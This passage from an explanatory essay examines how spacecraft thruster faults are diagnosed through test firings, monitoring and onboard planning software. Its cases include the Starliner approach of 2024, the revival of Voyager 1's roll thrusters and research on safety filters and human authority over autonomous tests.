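A preset response can also create a new danger. Boeing's Starliner capsule lost its forward motion near the space station on 6 June 2024 because its fault protection had shut off five thrusters. Sensor values on several thrusters were slightly above their normal limits, according to FOX 5 Atlanta's *Boeing Starliner spacecraft docks at ISS with NASA astronauts after dramatic approach*. Shutting off one suspect thruster is sensible when others can compensate, but here the fault protection shut off too many.

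Either Starliner's thrusters were healthy and the software's limits were wrong, or something physical was reducing their thrust. The crew and ground teams tested the thrusters by firing them. NASA's *Boeing's Crew Flight Test on Starliner Docks to Station* records that these "hot-fire" tests restored four of the five thrusters while the crew flew the capsule manually, 200 m from the station. FOX 5 Atlanta reported that Barry Wilmore flew the capsule and Sunita Williams fired the thrusters. They had to fire the thrusters a second time, and the capsule waited at 200 m for about an hour.

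The test was risky because every firing pushed a capsule that had already lost some of its control. The firings could also have heated the thrusters further, and heat turned out to be part of the problem. The main safeguards were the distance from the station, manual control and another stop at 10 m, where the teams checked the capsule again before docking. Not testing was also risky. According to The Space Review, NASA's investigators later endorsed the decision to continue because backing away for another attempt or returning to Earth at once could have made the thruster problems worse.

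The firings showed that four thrusters worked, but not why they had been shut off. At a news conference that afternoon, Boeing's programme manager, Mark Nappi, said that the firings had proved the thrusters healthy and that the data Boeing had put into the software were causing the shutdowns, as SpacePolicyOnline's *Boeing’s Starliner CFT Docks with ISS Despite Thruster Issues* (2024) reports. The investigators came to a different conclusion. The probable causes and contributing factors that SpaceQ (2026) quotes from their report are physical:

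- some of the oxidiser had turned to vapour on its way to the thrusters;
- Teflon parts in the oxidiser valves had bulged and restricted the flow;
- the guidance system's firing requests had put mechanical demands on the thrusters.

The test could not separate these explanations well, because a healthy thruster that the software had shut off by mistake would fire normally when tried again, and a thruster partly blocked by heat might do the same after an hour's rest. The result was enough for the decision to dock, which depended mainly on whether the thrusters worked at that moment, but not for the decision to bring the crew home in the capsule, because a fault caused by heat could come back.

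### Testing the thrusters while docked

Once Starliner had docked, engineers could test it with much less danger. They wanted as much data as possible at this stage because the service module, which carries these thrusters, would not be recovered after the flight (NASA, 2024). On 15 June they fired the thrusters while Wilmore and Williams sat in the cockpit to report how the firings sounded and felt, according to Boeing's *Recent Starliner Docked Activities* (2024). FLYING's *Stuck Boeing Starliner Completes Thruster Testing on Orbit* reports that all the thrusters performed at 80 to 100%, apart from one that had been shut down.

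On 27 July flight controllers fired 27 of the 28 thrusters in short bursts, one at a time. NASA (2024) reported that, in preliminary results, all 27 had returned to their preflight levels of thrust and chamber pressure. During the test, the teams also opened the valves that distribute helium, which pressurises the propulsion system, to measure helium leaks. They then closed the valves to stop the leaks.

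Firing one thruster at a time is the kind of simple fixed test that neither Ragan nor Kong and colleagues compared with their planners. It needs no search, because each result can be traced to the thruster that fired. The station also held the capsule in place, and pressure readings measure a thruster's health more directly than the vehicle's motion does. A free-flying craft with the same pressure sensors would need less elaborate tests than Ragan's simulated craft, whose faults had to be inferred from its motion.

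A short burst may still miss a fault that appears only after repeated firing. NASA therefore ran ground tests as well, and in September 2024 it brought Starliner back without the astronauts. On the way down, one of the crew module's 12 thrusters failed. These are separate from the service module's thrusters, so the tests of the service module could not have revealed the fault. The investigators found that a crew would have died if the one remaining thruster for that direction of control had also failed. According to SpaceQ, the leading theory is that leftover propellant and carbon dioxide had formed a corrosive acid.

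Engineers can also misdiagnose a fault when they have plenty of time. Ten thrusters failed on Starliner's first uncrewed flight in 2019 and three on its second in 2022. NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, wrote in a letter published by NASASpaceflight (2026) that the investigations of those flights often stopped at the direct cause and sometimes misidentified even that. In February 2026, NASA was still looking for the root causes of the 2024 failures.

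Boeing has since been redesigning the valve parts and adding a faster data recorder to measure thruster performance more precisely, according to Spaceflight Now's *NASA plans unpiloted Starliner test flight at end of year* (2026). Flight controllers also plan to exercise the thrusters thoroughly on the next flight, which Emily B's *Starliner to Return to Flight by January, Fly Crew in 2028* (2026) dates to January 2027. The flight is in effect a test action, and its most important safeguard is that it will carry no crew.

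### Reviving Voyager 1's roll thrusters

Voyager 1, launched in 1977, has to keep its antenna pointed at Earth. It controls its roll by tracking a guide star and firing small thrusters. In 2004 its primary roll thrusters stopped working after two of their heaters lost power. Engineers concluded that the heaters were probably beyond repair and switched to the backup thrusters, according to JPL's *NASA’s Voyager 1 Revives Backup Thrusters Before Command Pause* (2025). By 2025, residue was clogging the fuel tubes of the thrusters in use, and those thrusters could have stopped working as early as that autumn.

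The team went back to the old records. Michigan Public (2025) reports that in 2004, controllers had noticed that the heater switches had turned off on their own. This suggested another explanation, that a disturbance in the power circuits had moved the switches to the wrong position and the heaters still worked. Until someone tried the switches, the data could not distinguish the two explanations, because a broken heater and a heater without power are both cold.

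The test was to turn on the dormant thrusters and then try to restart their heaters. If the spacecraft drifted too far from its guide star in the meantime, its programming would fire those thrusters automatically. Firing them with the heaters still off could have caused a small explosion, so the team first pointed the star tracker as precisely as possible to make an automatic firing unlikely.

Voyager 1's engineers could not supervise the test as it happened, because a radio signal from the spacecraft takes more than 23 hours to reach Earth. A correction would have arrived about two days after the problem occurred. They also had to run the test before 4 May 2025, when the only antenna powerful enough to send the spacecraft commands was due to go offline for upgrades, with only brief periods of operation before February 2026.

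On 20 March the team saw the heater temperatures rise sharply within 20 minutes, which meant that the heaters worked and the thrusters were usable again. This result was nearly conclusive, because a broken heater could not have warmed up. If the heaters had stayed cold, the result would have been harder to interpret, because either the heaters could have been broken or the switches could have failed to move.

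The case also shows that the value of the same information can change over time. Voyager's mission manager, Kareem Badaruddin, said that the team was content to lose the primary thrusters in 2004 because it had "a perfectly good backup". A test in 2004 would have risked an explosion for thrusters that nobody needed. By 2025 the backup was failing, and losing roll control could have threatened the mission.

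### Software that chooses the tests

Chanthery and colleagues wanted to move the operators' switch-by-switch search on board. Their software, ActHyDiag, works out a plan of test actions from a model of the satellite and its possible faults. Engineers then turn the plan into an *onboard control procedure*, a small program that the satellite's computer can run without waiting for commands from the ground.

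Their test case was a data network in which up to six instruments send measurements to a shared memory. A faulty instrument can flood the network with oversized packets. Healthy instruments may then be unable to answer the computer's once-a-second health check, so several instruments look faulty at once. The diagnosis consists of switching off the instruments' network ports one after another until the rest respond again. If exactly one of six instruments is faulty, this takes at most five steps. Switching off half the suspected instruments each time would take at most three steps but interrupt more healthy ones. ActHyDiag can take such interruptions into account.

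ActHyDiag chooses test actions, and it ran on a physical test bench built by the manufacturer Thales Alenia Space. But the bench test left out the risk of collision, because switching off a network port doesn't move the satellite. Chanthery and colleagues had considered diagnosing faults among 16 or 24 thrusters, but decided that the more complicated model would add little to the experiment.

They also want diagnosis kept separate from the mission. The software would suspend normal operation for a test session and would have to guarantee that the test left enough resources and kept the satellite in its current mode. They reject plans that combine the two, like the informative climb that Blackmore and Williams designed, because a failure during the mission could mean losing the satellite. This rule is reasonable for a satellite that can pause, but a craft drifting towards an obstacle can't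 suspend operation to run a test.

Software on the ground can also choose tests. *Fault-Aware MPC for Robotic Fleet Communications Scheduling* (Schreiber, Eddy and Kochenderfer, 2026) considers satellites just after launch, when many of them compete for a few ground stations. If a satellite doesn't answer, its main radio may have failed, which is not urgent, or something may have gone wrong as it unfolded its parts, in which case its battery will run out within 6 to 24 hours. Both faults block normal contact, so the way to distinguish them is not to call again but to listen for the emergency beacon, which the satellite still sends if its radio has failed but not if the unfolding went wrong.

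The scheduler scores each possible contact by its chance of success plus a weighted reward for the expected reduction in entropy. In 200 simulated trials, it saved 59.8% of the satellites with lethal faults, compared with 9.0% for a scheduler that tracked only whether each satellite was alive or dead. Some of the improvement may come from better priorities rather than from tests, because the other lethal fault in the simulation shows up in the first successful contact. The tests are also unusually safe, since listening can't damage a satellite, though it takes up a slot that another satellite may need.

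### Monitors and safety filters

Other recent work moves different parts of fault diagnosis on board. *Information-Driven Fault Detection and Identification For Multi-Agent Spacecraft Systems* (Gupta, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2025) simulates several spacecraft inspecting another one in low Earth orbit. The software predicts how well the inspection should be going and treats a large shortfall as a sign of a fault. It then examines how the measure of progress varies with each craft's state to decide whether the problem lies in an inspection sensor, an actuator or a navigation sensor. The alarm threshold changes along the orbit because the view of the target does. The method only monitors the craft, which choose their orbits to inspect the target rather than to expose faults.

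Touma and colleagues' lander system also diagnoses faults mainly by monitoring, using a model of how the hardware should behave. It can then retry an action, restart a component or recalibrate a damaged robot arm without help from Earth. The team tested it on a lander with a robotic arm at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.

*The Safe Trusted Autonomy for Responsible Space Program* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) describes a safety filter for satellites controlled by a neural network. The filter checks 14 limits at once, covering motion, power, temperature and nearby objects. It uses control barrier functions for most of them and switches to a backup for those that don't fit that form, such as fuel use. A diagnostic planner would need a similar filter, though this one doesn't diagnose faults or choose tests. The programme was designed for a hypothetical mission and tested in simulation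 and in a laboratory where drones stood in for satellites.

These five papers report only ground tests, but spacecraft have monitored their own health in flight. Hobbs and colleagues list NASA's Deep Space One, launched in 1998, whose software ran the spacecraft without human supervision for a total of 24 hours. They also list the small satellite ASTERIA, which estimated the state of its own hardware in a 2018–2019 demonstration. They describe no flight in which software chose thruster firings to find a fault.

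### What stands between the laboratory and flight

*Processor speed* is the most easily measured obstacle. Ragan's floating robot completed about 85 simulations per decision on a 1.1 GHz processor. On a flight computer a tenth as fast, the same planning time would allow eight or nine simulations, fewer than the 20 actions the planner chooses from. Guaranteed tests face a similar problem. Chanthery and colleagues judged that the complexity of one related method, which also uses mixed-integer optimisation, severely limits its use on board. A safety filter needs less computation, and Hobbs and colleagues have timed their neural network and filter on spacecraft processors.

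Verification may be a harder problem than speed. Today's fault protection is highly deterministic, so engineers can check each alarm and its response before launch. They can't check every case in advance for a tree search, because it draws random samples and its choice depends on the belief and on how long it has run. Engineers could certify a safety filter instead of the planner, but the two may still affect each other. Hobbs and colleagues found that neural networks trained with a filter can come to depend on it in risky states unless the training penalises them for triggering it. This dependence would be risky in a spacecraft with a thruster fault, because the fault could also stop the filter's corrections from working.

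The *fault model* would have to represent how real thrusters fail. Ragan's assumption of a constant fault would not suit Starliner, where heat and the demand for firings probably contributed to the fault, so a thruster's strength could depend on how often it had fired recently. A test firing would then change the strength it was meant to measure, and a planner that didn't model this effect could keep weakening a thruster by firing it repeatedly to become more certain about it. ActHyDiag's models can include an "unknown" mode for unanticipated faults, which avoids a false diagnosis, but that mode can't be used to predict what the next firing will do.

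Fuel limits how many tests a spacecraft can run, and software that is free to fire thrusters can waste it. On Starliner's first flight, according to NASASpaceflight, an error in the mission clock led to excessive firings that used a large amount of propellant and left the capsule in the wrong orbit. A planner using a wrong estimate of the spacecraft's state could do similar damage. A fixed fuel allowance for diagnosis would limit the loss, but would sometimes stop a useful test early.

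The last obstacle is *authority*. During Starliner's approach, people could weigh a test against the alternatives and depart from the plan. Isaacman wrote that "flight rules were appropriately challenged". An onboard planner would have to be given a number for acceptable risk before launch, and people may not agree on one. The investigators found that NASA and Boeing evaluated risk differently, and that Boeing and two NASA programmes had overlapping responsibilities.

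The 90% limit in Ragan's experiments would be too low near a crewed station. At a limit of 99.9%, his sampling test would need at least 999 samples to approve any plan, but his planner draws only 100. Better escape manoeuvres would make a strict limit easier to meet, but someone would still have to choose the limit.

In the system that Hobbs and colleagues describe, a human operator sets the safety limits and can override the software with direct commands. This lets operators control tests that can wait for their reply. A spacecraft ten seconds from an obstacle has no time for that, so its operators would have to authorise the tests in advance, without knowing which fault it will have.
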